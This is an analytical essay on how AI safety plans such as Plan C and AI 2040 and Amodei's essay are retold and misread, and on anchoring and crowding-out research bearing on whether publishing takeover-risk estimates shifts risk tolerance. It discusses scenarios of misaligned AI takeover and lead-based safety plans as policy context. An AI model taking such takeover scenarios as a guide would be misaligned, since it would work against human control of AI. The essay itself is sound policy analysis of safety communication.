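A 2026 roadmap for Plan C, in which the leading AI company uses its lead to work on safety, is much blunter. Its authors assume that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors and that the company's leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce takeover risk, such as slowing down for several months. Even so, they write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". The company lacks the time and resources to make itself safe. It will sometimes go ahead despite substantial risk because it faces greater risks from outside, and it won't necessarily know how large the risk is. The authors recommend the plan only as the best use of limited resources, and they expect companies to act much less reasonably.

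It would take some effort to read that as an endorsement, but the word "responsible" could cause trouble. The roadmap applies it to a company that leans toward proceeding and will accept a large chance of takeover to improve its odds of winning. This may even be a generous guess about how the better companies would behave. But an executive could quote the word "responsible" without mentioning that the company is gambling with everyone's future.

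The placement of a warning also matters. A sympathetic and careful writer, who had plainly read the warnings, condensed the roadmap into a forum post. The post keeps these passages, but puts them under an explanation of Plan C for readers new to the term. It opens with a one-sentence summary that describes the roadmap as covering what a responsible company "should ideally focus on". A reader who stops there won't learn that the most likely result may be losing control of the world.

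In his 2026 response to *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's long essay on the dangers of AI, Greenblatt complained that Amodei made Anthropic sound as if it had the risk under control. He agreed with the essay's core message, that AI poses massive risks and humanity may well manage them badly. But he put the chance of AI takeover at perhaps 20% even in a scenario he considered optimistic, where Anthropic had a three-month lead to spend on being careful. He also worried that people who skimmed the essay might not realise that Amodei's term "autonomy risks" included a real possibility of most people dying.

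Greenblatt wanted Amodei to separate what a reasonable government should do, given Amodei's beliefs about the danger, from what Amodei thinks should happen while political will is limited. He guessed that Amodei would support very strong government action if the will for it existed. But Amodei had called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", arguing that others would carry on and nobody could enforce an agreement. A reader can't tell from this whether Amodei would want a halt if one were possible. The answer matters a great deal to halt advocates, because they can campaign to change what is possible. Greenblatt had already made the separation in his own five plans, and any plan writer could make it in a couple of sentences.

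Greenblatt and a commenter, both well-informed, read Amodei's essay closely and disagreed about how much danger Amodei had admitted to. The commenter found the essay less reassuring, replying that Amodei had called legislation the only solution, which implies that a lot of risk remains even if the leading company behaves well. But the commenter granted that Amodei made Anthropic's own models sound fairly safe, so long as the company could keep up its current effort on safety.

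### A caveat that a professional reader missed

In 2025 William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for a worldwide halt. MacAskill called their proposal extremely unlikely to happen, possibly harmful, and a distraction from technical and governance work. He also wrote, "I think the risk of misaligned AI takeover is enormously important."

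Bensinger took the review to mean that MacAskill wasn't too worried and saw the status quo as basically good. In a public reply, he wrote that MacAskill was more or less calling on governments to sit back and let companies build superintelligence. Shlegeris thought this was a ridiculous caricature and asked him about the review's sentence on takeover. Bensinger said it hadn't stuck out to him. For all he could tell, "enormously important" might have been a polite way of describing a 1-in-10,000 chance. MacAskill had given a range of 1–10% on a podcast. Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident, but he still expected most readers to get a similar impression. The review had more than 100,000 views on Twitter.

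MacAskill denied most of the opinions that Bensinger had attributed to him, but was "somewhat sympathetic" to the criticism that his review had a "missing mood", meaning that its tone didn't match the gravity of what he believed. Bensinger had illustrated the right mood with a family boarding a plane that had a one-in-ten chance of crashing. They might board if it were the only plane out of a war zone, but they would be loud about how desperate they were. MacAskill acknowledged that many of his readers wouldn't know his broader views. He added that having the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable, and that the current situation was crazy.

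This episode is weak evidence of how a lawmaker would read *AI 2040*, because it involved a book review rather than a plan, and Bensinger is an unusual reader. He works for the organisation that produced the book, and he already thought of MacAskill as an optimist. But the episode does show how an explicit caveat can fail. MacAskill stated his concern in plain English, and Bensinger, who works in communications, passed over it because the rest of the piece seemed to suggest the opposite. A number would have been harder to misread, because 1–10% is clearly different from 1 in 10,000.

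MacAskill also gave an example of misreading, but in his the misunderstood message came from advocates of a halt. He once tried to persuade someone to start funding AI safety who took takeover risk very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on the field. The conversation failed because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, and was annoyed to keep hearing what seemed such a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was largely responsible for the misunderstanding.

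### What was left of *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* is a better test of what happens when other people retell a plan, because journalists and critics wrote about it immediately. The AI Futures Project had hedged by using the phrase "least bad plan" in the subtitle. In the announcement, it described the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction and warned that summaries wouldn't do it justice.

Axios summarised the group's prescription as "slow everything down". Mowshowitz, who assumed that most people discussing the plan would never read it, listed the five ideas that he thought would survive, with the most discussed first:

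1. We should slow down AI development.
2. To do that, we should make a deal with China.
3. We should monitor the world's major sources of computing power.
4. Each side should be able to destroy the other's computing power if the deal fails.
5. Everything will still happen very fast, with superintelligence by 2040.

His list leaves out the chance that the plan ends in catastrophe, and so do the Axios and Semafor articles. Semafor described the plan as a "temporary pause" in frontier research, and Lawfare introduced it to podcast listeners as a pathway to "delaying superintelligence". Hostile readers made the plan sound even stricter. Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the proposal as "pause and let us figure out what to do". Larsen told him that the plan was to scale quickly to AIs as capable as top human experts, and only then pause. Tabarrok answered that its number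 one recommendation was still to buy time.

People who repeated the plan dropped its conditions, as halt advocates would predict, but they presented it as a call to slow down, not as a sign that experts consider this much risk acceptable. Their mistakes mostly made the plan sound closer to a halt than it is. This isn't very surprising, since a call to slow AI down is news and people who dislike the idea have good reason to repeat it.

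The Axios article still gives halt advocates reason to worry. It reported that, according to the researchers, people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down "so the world is ready when it comes". The researchers had in fact treated a shutdown as a serious option, and Kokotajlo's 15% chance of catastrophe hardly describes a world that is ready. Someone who read only Axios would think that experts had ruled out a halt and that a slowdown would be enough. That reader never sees the 15% figure, so it can't influence how much risk they accept, but it can't warn them either.

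Semafor's article was more cheerful. Kokotajlo told its reporter that the group were "not exactly de-growthers". The reporter concluded that AI safety and rapid economic growth "can be the same thing", and wondered whether optimism might sell safety better than fear had. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that the group would probably annoy a lot of people with clumsy framing. He hoped that savvier people would turn the plan into something compelling, but they would be tempted to leave out the chance of failure.

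Even close readers had trouble with the caveat that the scenario was a recommendation. Richard Ngo, who had helped critique the plan while the group was writing it, complained that he couldn't easily tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism. Mowshowitz reports that many people had the same difficulty. Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the two, but it only helps readers who know it exists. Ngo also wanted to remove the dates because he thought people would fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz disagreed because he thought some people will always stop at the headline and were never going to engage with the rest.

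If he is right about them, a caveat has to be in the headline to help. "The least bad plan we currently know of" was an attempt at a headline caveat, but neither Axios nor Semafor repeated it. Nobody has surveyed these outlets' readers, so we know what was in the articles but can only guess at what readers believed afterward. We also don't know how they would have reacted to a clearer warning, although experimenters have studied a similar question by telling people how little a weak measure achieves.

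### Why Plan C might fare differently

*AI 2040* still sounds strict when summarized in one sentence because it asks governments for strict measures. A similar summary of Plan C would be something like "a responsible company should stay in the lead and spend a few months on safety". The warning about takeover would probably be among the first things cut, since it isn't one of the instructions. Mowshowitz summarized the version of Plan C in *AI 2040* in one line, as "roughly the AI 2027 scenario, with a bit more awareness". That description means almost nothing unless the reader remembers how badly *AI 2027* ends, which is what makes it alarming.

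Different people would also retell Plan C. Opponents of a slowdown helped to spread the strict version of *AI 2040*. Plan C is most useful to executives who want to show that they can go ahead responsibly, and they have little reason to mention that its authors think it is at least about as likely to fail as to succeed.

The reception of Amodei's essay suggests how the public might receive a plan of this kind. He wanted democracies to deny chips to autocracies and so gain a few years' lead, which they could then "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. This is much the same idea as Plan C, with countries in place of companies. The press mostly treated the essay as a warning. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) put the warning in its headline. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*,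 recommended the essay to readers of *Fortune* more for its remedies than its warnings. Greenblatt's fear that skimmers would miss the danger was at least partly wrong.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought that Amodei was trying to help while also "narrowing the window of potential actions". He read Amodei as saying that AI might kill everyone and we should take this seriously, but not so seriously that we call for too great a sacrifice. He linked to a summary with three million views that presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. Someone who read that summary could easily have become both more worried about AI and more confident that carrying on carefully was the moderate course. A stronger warning about the risk wouldn't have prevented that. Readers would also have needed to know what Amodei would do if governments were willing, which Greenblatt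 had asked him to say.

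## Can a published number change how much risk people will accept?

Axios and Semafor left Kokotajlo's 15% out of their articles on *AI 2040*, but some lawmakers and executives will read the figure. Anchoring is one of the best-established findings in psychology, after half a century of study, but most of the experiments ask people to estimate a fact, such as the height of a mountain. How much danger to accept is a decision, and the evidence on decisions is thinner and more mixed.

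### How anchoring works

In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1974, *Judgment under Uncertainty*) spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among people who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

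Researchers often measure the strength of anchoring with an index, which divides the gap between the two groups' answers by the gap between their anchors. Here it is

(45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 20/55 = 0.36.

An index of 0 would mean that people ignored the wheel, and an index of 1 would mean that their answers were as far apart as the anchors.

Tversky and Kahneman blamed insufficient adjustment. On this account a person starts at the anchor, moves toward something more plausible, and stops too early. Someone who starts at 65 comes down only to the top of the range she finds believable, while someone who starts at 10 climbs only to the bottom of it. The psychologist Birte Englich points out a gap in this explanation. If an anchor is already believable, nobody has a reason to adjust away from it, yet believable anchors also influence people, as Englich (2006) notes in *Blind or Biased?*

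According to the main rival account, selective accessibility, people recall evidence that fits the anchor. To decide whether an answer could be near the anchor, a person looks for reasons why it might be, and those reasons are still on her mind when she gives her own answer. A senator wondering whether a 15% chance of takeover could be acceptable might think of the diseases AI could cure and the danger of losing to China. She would then set her own limit with those reasons in mind and think less about the dangers of a takeover.

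Tests have cast doubt on both accounts. If people adjust step by step, hurrying them should leave them closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 participants and couldn't confirm it. They proposed discarding the current version of the model, though they still thought some kind of adjustment was the most promising explanation. Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had failed to replicate one of the key results for selective accessibility. Psychologists are therefore much more confident that anchoring happens than they are about why, which makes it risky to assume that an effect on estimates will carry over to risk tolerance.

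The anchoring effect has held up under unusually hard testing. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated 13 psychological experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and included four anchoring questions. In one, some participants were told that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet and others that it is lower than 45,500 feet, and then all were asked to estimate its height. The average answers were about 11,800 and 34,500 feet, respectively. All four questions produced a significant anchoring effect in all 36 samples. In the same project, a famous finding that a glimpse of the American flag makes people more conservative did not replicate.

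Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 results in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, and it remained large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means the typical person shown a high number gives a higher answer than about 80% of people shown a low one.

### Estate agents and judges

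Students guessing the height of Everest may be a poor guide to how lawmakers and executives behave, because lawmakers have advisers and executives know their industry. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) tested professionals by sending estate agents to tour a house in Tucson, an experiment Scott Plous describes in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. An appraiser had valued the house at $135,000. The agents had twenty minutes to look around and a ten-page packet with details of the house and of recent sales nearby. The packets were identical except for the asking price, which ranged from $119,900 to $149,900.

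Agents who saw the lowest asking price valued the house at $114,204 on average, and agents who saw the highest valued it at $128,754. That gives an index of 0.49, higher than the one from the wheel of fortune. Only one agent in ten listed the asking price among their top three considerations. Valuations didn't always rise with the asking price, since agents who saw $139,900 gave slightly lower valuations than agents who saw $129,900. A later experiment with estate agents, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, produced a higher index of 0.67.

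Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, tested whether legal professionals are influenced by a number that, unlike a house's asking price, carries no information. In one study, judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number had been picked at random. Those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences, averaging about six months compared with about four, according to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*

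Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in another study junior lawyers rolled the dice themselves. The researchers had loaded the dice to produce a three or a nine. When asked, 79% of the lawyers said the result was irrelevant to their decision, but those who rolled a nine still gave longer sentences than those who rolled a three.

In an earlier experiment, judges considered a rape case in which a computer science student, instead of a prosecutor, demanded a sentence. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports that judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months.

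| Judgment | Anchors | Answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| African share of UN members (Tversky and Kahneman) | 10% and 65% | 25% and 45% | 0.36 |
| Height of Everest (Klein and colleagues) | 2,000 and 45,500 feet | 11,800 and 34,500 feet | 0.52 |
| San Francisco to New York (Klein and colleagues) | 1,500 and 6,000 miles | 2,850 and 3,990 miles | 0.25 |
| Value of a house, by estate agents (Northcraft and Neale) | $119,900 and $149,900 | $114,204 and $128,754 | 0.49 |
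| Sentence for rape, by judges (Mussweiler and colleagues) | 12 and 34 months | Almost 8 months apart | About 0.35 |
| Sentence for shoplifting, by judges and prosecutors (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack) | 3 and 9 months | About 4 and 6 months | About 0.33 |

Across this research, Englich found that experienced judges differed from junior lawyers only in being more confident in their sentences, which were just as biased. Some other researchers have found experts less susceptible than novices, while others have found them more susceptible. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, a recent preprint, describes these conflicting findings and favors the view that expertise protects against anchoring. Knowing the particular subject probably helps more than general professional experience does. In Klein and colleagues' data, anchors had the weakest effect on estimates of the distance from San Francisco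 to New York, which many Americans roughly know. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the risk of AI takeover.

### Which numbers have the most influence?

The wider evidence contradicts the suggestion, from Englich and her colleagues' dice study, that any number can sway people's judgment. Schley and Weingarten found that the effect shrinks or disappears when people know the anchor is random or merely happen to see it nearby. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, likewise found that less informative numbers had weaker effects. A forecaster's published estimate is informative and not random, so it should have more influence than a number from a wheel of fortune.

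Part of that influence is reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about takeover risk should revise her estimate when she learns that Kokotajlo puts it at 15% under his own plan. It would be much less reasonable for her to raise how much risk she will accept.

Absurd anchors also shift people's estimates. George Quattrone and his colleagues asked people whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and whether the average textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53. Plous reports that these anchors had as much effect as plausible ones. Quattrone's team concluded that the effect grows as the anchor gets more extreme and eventually levels off. The metastudy also found larger effects for more extreme anchors. By that logic, a warning of a 90% chance of doom should shift people's estimates at least as much as a 15% estimate would.

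Mussweiler found in 2001 that people's estimates still leaned toward an anchor they had considered a week earlier. That effect may not last for a lawmaker who reads a plan in July and votes on a bill the following spring, after seeing dozens of other figures.

Warning people about anchoring does little good, but a competing number may help. Plous suggests thinking of an equally extreme figure in the other direction. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a review of legal experiments, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) found that such counter-anchors help only somewhat. Even so, an author who estimates a 15% risk but would ideally accept no more than 0.15% could easily print both figures in the same sentence.

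### From estimates to risk tolerance

Plous ran the experiment whose subject is closest to AI takeover. Between 1985 and 1987 he surveyed more than 2,000 people about the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Before asking for their estimates, he asked some of them whether the chance was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% or 99%. Compared with people who saw no number, the first group gave lower estimates and the second gave higher ones. The effect did not seem to depend on how much people knew or worried about nuclear war. So anchors can shift beliefs even about a catastrophe that people have considered and care about. But Plous did not ask people how high a chance of war they would accept.

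Studies of legal decisions are more relevant to risk tolerance than studies of factual estimates, such as the height of Everest. No measurement can determine how long a shoplifter should spend on probation, so a judge has to decide what is appropriate, as a lawmaker does when she sets a limit on risk. Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions, with 8,549 participants in total. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one, which compared one anchor with another. The smaller figure is the better guide here, since the alternative to publishing a number is usually to publish none. The researchers also found some signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

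Legal limits can act as anchors too. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, studied more than 600 trial judges in three countries. In one of their hypothetical cases, judges who learned of a legal cap on damages awarded more than judges who didn't know about it, even though legislatures impose caps to keep awards down. A law that allowed companies to run at most a 10% risk of takeover might similarly lead people who had never considered the matter to see 9% as acceptable.

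Political preferences may be just as easy to influence. In an experiment by Lalot and colleagues (2019), Swiss university students read a proposal to admit a high or a low number of immigrants, then gave the number they favored. The proposal affected students across the political spectrum about equally, according to *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*. This is probably the closest parallel to the halt advocates' concern, since the students were saying how much of something contentious their country should accept. But they were answering a questionnaire and did not have to defend their answers to voters.

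Experiments on prices give weaker support. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would pay a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number for a bottle of wine and other goods. Students with higher digits then offered much more. But in 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis rolled dice in front of 79 students, asked at what price they would sell similar goods, and found no effect from the number rolled. In *Anchoring in Economics* (2020), Li, Maniadis and Sedikides combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than the early experiments had suggested. The price people will accept for a good is a kind of tolerance, so these results are a reason to expect a published risk figure to have less effect than the experiments on estimates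 imply.

Another reason to expect a smaller effect is that anchoring weakens when the anchor and the answer concern different things, as Englich reports and Schley and Weingarten also report. If people compare a building's height with some number, the number should affect their guess about its height more than their guess about its width. In the courtroom experiments, the anchor and the answer were both sentences, and in Lalot's experiment both were numbers of immigrants to admit. Kokotajlo's 15% is a forecast, whereas the halt advocates are worried about a limit. Both are probabilities of takeover, so they may be close enough for the effect to carry over, but none of these experiments gave people a forecast of a catastrophe and then asked how much risk they would accept.

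The most dangerous numbers may be those that people propose as limits, and some of these come from critics of the risk. Plous cites a newspaper columnist who argued in 1986 that a missile defense might not be good enough even if it stopped 99% of Soviet weapons. The columnist wanted readers to doubt missile defense, but gave them 99% as a starting point for judging how well it worked. A halt advocate who calls a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable runs a similar risk. Readers may conclude that the limit should be a little below 10%, even if the advocate would have set it at one in a million.

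### Would a published figure raise tolerance or lower it?

Considering a number, or anchor, can move people's estimates up or down toward it. In 1995, Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman asked students how long the Mississippi is. The median answer was 800 miles among students given no anchor, 300 among those first asked whether the river was longer than 70 miles, and 1,500 among those first asked about 2,000 miles. Whether a published risk figure raises or lowers the risk readers will accept therefore depends on how much they would have accepted before seeing it.

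Take a plan with a 20% residual risk, and suppose that the figure moves everyone's risk tolerance 36% of the way toward it. This is only an illustration, because the 0.36 comes from guesses about the United Nations. A reader who would have accepted a 1% risk now accepts

1 + 0.36 × (20 − 1) = 7.8%, or about 8%.

A reader who would have accepted 50% now accepts

50 − 0.36 × (50 − 20) = 39.2%, or about 39%.

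The first reader now accepts eight times as much risk, while the second accepts less. If people judge small probabilities by their ratios, a rise from 1% to 2% feels as large as one from 10% to 20%. The same pull would then raise the first reader's limit to only about 3% and lower the second's to 36%.

The first reader still rejects the plan's 20% risk and the second still accepts it, because a pull of less than 100% can't move anyone past the anchor. Anchoring on a plan's own figure therefore can't make that plan acceptable to someone who would otherwise have found it too dangerous, but it can make somewhat safer policies acceptable. The first reader would now settle for a policy with a 7% risk, which is Greenblatt's estimate for Plan A, when she might have held out for a halt. The second would now reject a race with a 45% risk, which she would once have allowed. The halt advocates' argument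 therefore applies only to an audience that starts out strict.

The same figure can also change how dangerous people think the plan is. Suppose someone believes Plan A carries a 2% risk and is willing to accept 5%. He reads Kokotajlo's 15%, and his estimate moves 36% of the way toward it, to 6.7%. If his tolerance stays at 5%, he turns against the plan. If his tolerance moves by the same fraction, it rises to 8.6% and he still supports the plan. Whenever both move by the same fraction, whichever was larger stays larger, so nobody's verdict on the plan changes. Publishing the figure makes the plan more acceptable to people like him only if it moves their tolerance more than their estimates. Most of the evidence for anchoring comes from estimates, so it slightly favors the opposite prediction, that a 15% figure alarms people who had assumed the risk was small.

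### Middle options and changing norms

A plan could also make a risk more acceptable without any number, by changing what the risk is compared with or what people feel free to say. Itamar Simonson demonstrated the effect of comparison in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), where he found that a product tends to gain buyers when a new option makes it the middle choice. He called this the compromise effect. In a 1992 study, he and Tversky offered people two cameras, at about $170 and $240, and half chose each. When they added a third at about $470, 57% chose the $240 camera, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive.

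If people choose policies the way they choose cameras, adding a shutdown to a choice between a race and Plan A should help both stricter options. Halt advocates fear the reverse, where someone adds Plan A to a choice between a race and a shutdown. A new middle option must take supporters from one side or the other, and the camera experiment doesn't show which, because Simonson and Tversky added an option at the end of the range rather than in the middle.

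Simonson also found that the compromise effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others. Lawmakers spend much of their time justifying their choices, and "I chose the moderate option" is an easy defense. But they also have a party, donors and constituents who already want something, so the set of options may influence them less than it influences a shopper comparing unfamiliar cameras.

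In survey experiments reported in *Centrist by Comparison* (2017), Gábor Simonovits found that a more extreme position made a mainstream position on the same side of the political spectrum look more moderate. This supports the idea behind the Overton window and gives halt advocates a reason to want someone to campaign for something even stricter than a shutdown. But a voter could come to see Plan A as more moderate and still think that a 15% chance of catastrophe is intolerable.

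People may also hold a view privately and wait until it seems respectable to say so. Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin studied this in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). Shortly before the 2016 American election, they recruited people in states that Donald Trump was almost certain to win and offered to donate money on their behalf to an anti-immigration group. When the offer was private, 54% agreed. When participants thought someone might learn of their decision, only 34% did. The researchers told another group that Trump was sure to win their state, and in that group the gap between private and public donations disappeared. After Trump won the election, the gap disappeared even among people who hadn't received that information. People had become more willing to donate publicly, but there was little sign that their private views had shifted.

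An executive who privately considers a 15% risk worth taking might similarly keep quiet until respected safety researchers publish a plan with that figure in it. The plan would make his view easier to admit without changing it. But the participants in the 2016 experiment responded to evidence that millions of their neighbors agreed with them, and a plan by six researchers is much weaker evidence of what most people think. The same effect could also help people who want less risk. A senator who privately wants a halt might feel able to say so if the shutdown option in *AI 2040* made that position seem respectable.

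## Does offering a partial measure reduce support for a stronger one?

A plan could reduce support for a halt without changing anyone's risk tolerance. A lawmaker might still think a 15% chance of takeover is intolerable, but stop supporting a halt because an easier option is available. This is called crowding out, where the offer of a weaker measure reduces support for a stronger one. Most experiments on it concern climate change, and the stronger measure is usually a carbon tax, which raises the price of anything that produces carbon emissions.

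### A tax and a nudge

In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on how offering a nudge affects support for a tax. A nudge is a policy that steers people without charging them or forbidding anything. Theirs required electricity companies to sign households up for renewable energy by default, but let anyone opt out. In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. Half could introduce a carbon tax of $40 per ton or do nothing. The other half could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second.

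People in the second group could have chosen both the tax and the nudge, but about a fifth of the tax's expected supporters did not choose the tax.

The researchers then repeated the test with variations. In some versions, participants decided on the nudge before they heard about the tax, and in others the nudge and the tax concerned pensions.

| Comparison | Participants | Support for the tax without the nudge | Support for the tax with the nudge |
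|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Carbon tax, costs stressed, second test | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax, offered with a pension nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, after deciding on the nudge | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Social security tax, after a pension nudge | 401 | 59% | 41% |
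| Carbon tax, policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Social security tax, policy graduates | 320 | 64% | 54% |

The size of the effect varies even between nearly identical tests. In two that stressed the costs, support fell by 8 points and 19 points, and neither of the 8-point falls was statistically significant on its own. Across the pooled climate experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, about half the effect of anchors on legal decisions.

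A pension nudge left support for the carbon tax unchanged, so reluctance to adopt two policies at once doesn't explain why the green nudge reduced it. Considering the tax first didn't reduce support for the green nudge, which was about 86% either way.

Hagmann and his colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Participants generally rated it at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. But even those who knew the tax was stronger became less willing to adopt it once the nudge was available, so misjudging the two policies' effects can't be the whole explanation.

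In the last experiment, with 757 participants, the researchers tried to reverse the drop in support for the tax. Support was 70% among people who considered the tax first and 60% among people who considered the nudge first. It was 72% in a third group, who also considered the nudge first but learned that it would have only a small effect because most emissions came from other sources. Support for the nudge was only slightly lower with this information, at 79% compared with 82%.

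This is encouraging for plan authors, who could state how much danger would remain under their plan and lose few supporters. But it is only one experiment, and its participants read the disclosure moments before they chose, whereas press coverage of a plan may leave the disclosure out.

### How much support can a halt afford to lose?

The nudge experiments also give a rough way to fill in the break-even formula, which compares the support a plan takes from a halt (*b*) with the support it takes from racing (*a*). In this analogy, the tax stands for a halt, the nudge for a plan, and doing nothing for racing.

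In the first experiment, offering the nudge reduced support for the tax by 15 percentage points. With the nudge available, 77% of participants wanted it and 55% wanted the tax, so between 22% and 45% wanted the nudge alone, depending on how many chose both. Fifteen points of that group would otherwise have chosen the tax, and the remaining 7 to 30 points would otherwise have chosen to do nothing. That puts *b*/*a* between about 0.5 and 2.3. In the later climate experiments that offered the same choice, the ratio was between about 0.14 and 0.86.

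On the figures closest to Kokotajlo's estimates, publication does harm only if the ratio exceeds 4, and the ratios in these experiments are all far below that. On the pessimist's figures, the threshold is 0.07, and all the ratios exceed it. For a plan that removes only a little of the danger of racing, the threshold is 0.14, and nearly all the ratios exceed it. So if people treated AI policies as these participants treated climate policies, publishing *AI 2040* would be worthwhile for someone who shares Kokotajlo's view of the risks, but publishing a weak checklist for companies would not. The comparison is crude, because a share of survey answers isn't a probability that governments will act, but it shows that crowding out on this scale is enough to affect whether a plan is worth publishing.

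### Feeling that one has done enough

People may also withdraw support from a strong measure because they have already done something themselves. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, a campaign in Japan urged households to save electricity. About four years later, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) surveyed some 12,000 people there. Half of them received a checklist and ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken. They were about 13% less likely to support a higher carbon tax than those who received no checklist, according to *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017).

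Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who hadn't received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A list with a single easy action made no clear difference, as Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* reports. Werfel concluded that the long checklist had made people feel they had made enough progress.

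That explanation fits a company better than it fits a reader of *AI 2040*. Nobody has carried out a treaty between the United States and China, so readers can't feel that the work is finished. But a safety team that has worked through half of Hobbhahn's measures has real achievements, and the chief executive may sincerely believe that the company has done its share.

Other studies of this kind of reminder have had mixed results. In a New Zealand study of 1,846 owners of small rural properties, described by Landcare Research, those who read about the importance of individual action became less supportive of climate policy for farming. But Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) found in *Moderating spillover* that thinking about one's own green behavior rarely reduced support for climate policy. It did so only when the policy seemed to put its costs on individuals instead of industry. A halt would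 put its first costs on industry, which is a reason to expect less crowding out among voters than among people who work for AI companies.

The broadest recent test is *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 303 people in Iran, 308 Australian students and about 620 other Australians. Participants rated the effectiveness of eight or ten climate measures. Some saw mostly or only changes that individuals could make, such as choosing a renewable electricity plan, while others saw mostly or only government policies. The mix had no significant effect on their support for government action in any of the three samples, or on how necessary they thought it was.

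This counts against the idea that merely hearing about a modest measure makes people lose interest in a bigger one. It doesn't overturn the nudge experiments, because the participants rated measures and didn't have to decide which ones to adopt. Ghasemi and colleagues also reviewed earlier work and found studies on both sides. An earlier meta-analysis by Geiger and colleagues (2021) found no consistent tendency for one green behavior to encourage or discourage others, though it dealt more with people's habits than with their politics.

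If a modest measure does reduce support for a stronger one, presenting it differently may help. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends describing small actions as steps toward a larger goal. A plan author could likewise present Plan A's chip inspections as a step toward a shutdown, though Hobbhahn's measures would be harder to describe that way.

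### Backup plans for the climate

Solar geoengineering is a closer parallel to a harm-reduction plan than household recycling. It would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Its researchers mostly see it as an addition to cutting emissions, in case the cuts come too late. Critics have worried for decades that even discussing it will reduce support for cutting emissions, much as advocates of halting AI development worry about plans for a world that fails to halt it.

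Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested whether reading about solar geoengineering makes people less willing to support other climate action. Each of the 2,284 American participants read three short texts, including two on abortion and gene editing that helped disguise the study's purpose. The third text covered climate change and solar geoengineering for one group, climate change and ordinary ways of cutting emissions for another, and racism for the last. Participants could then donate some of the money they had earned to a climate charity. In the geoengineering group 15.4% did so, compared with 14.3% and 14.8% in the other two. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they clicked on a climate petition or how strongly they supported a carbon tax.

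These results are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Average support for the tax was 3.71 on a five-point scale in the geoengineering group and about 3.8 in the other two. The researchers could rule out only changes of more than about 0.2 points in support for the tax and more than 5 percentage points in donations. A halt advocate with the pessimist's estimates would care about losses much smaller than these.

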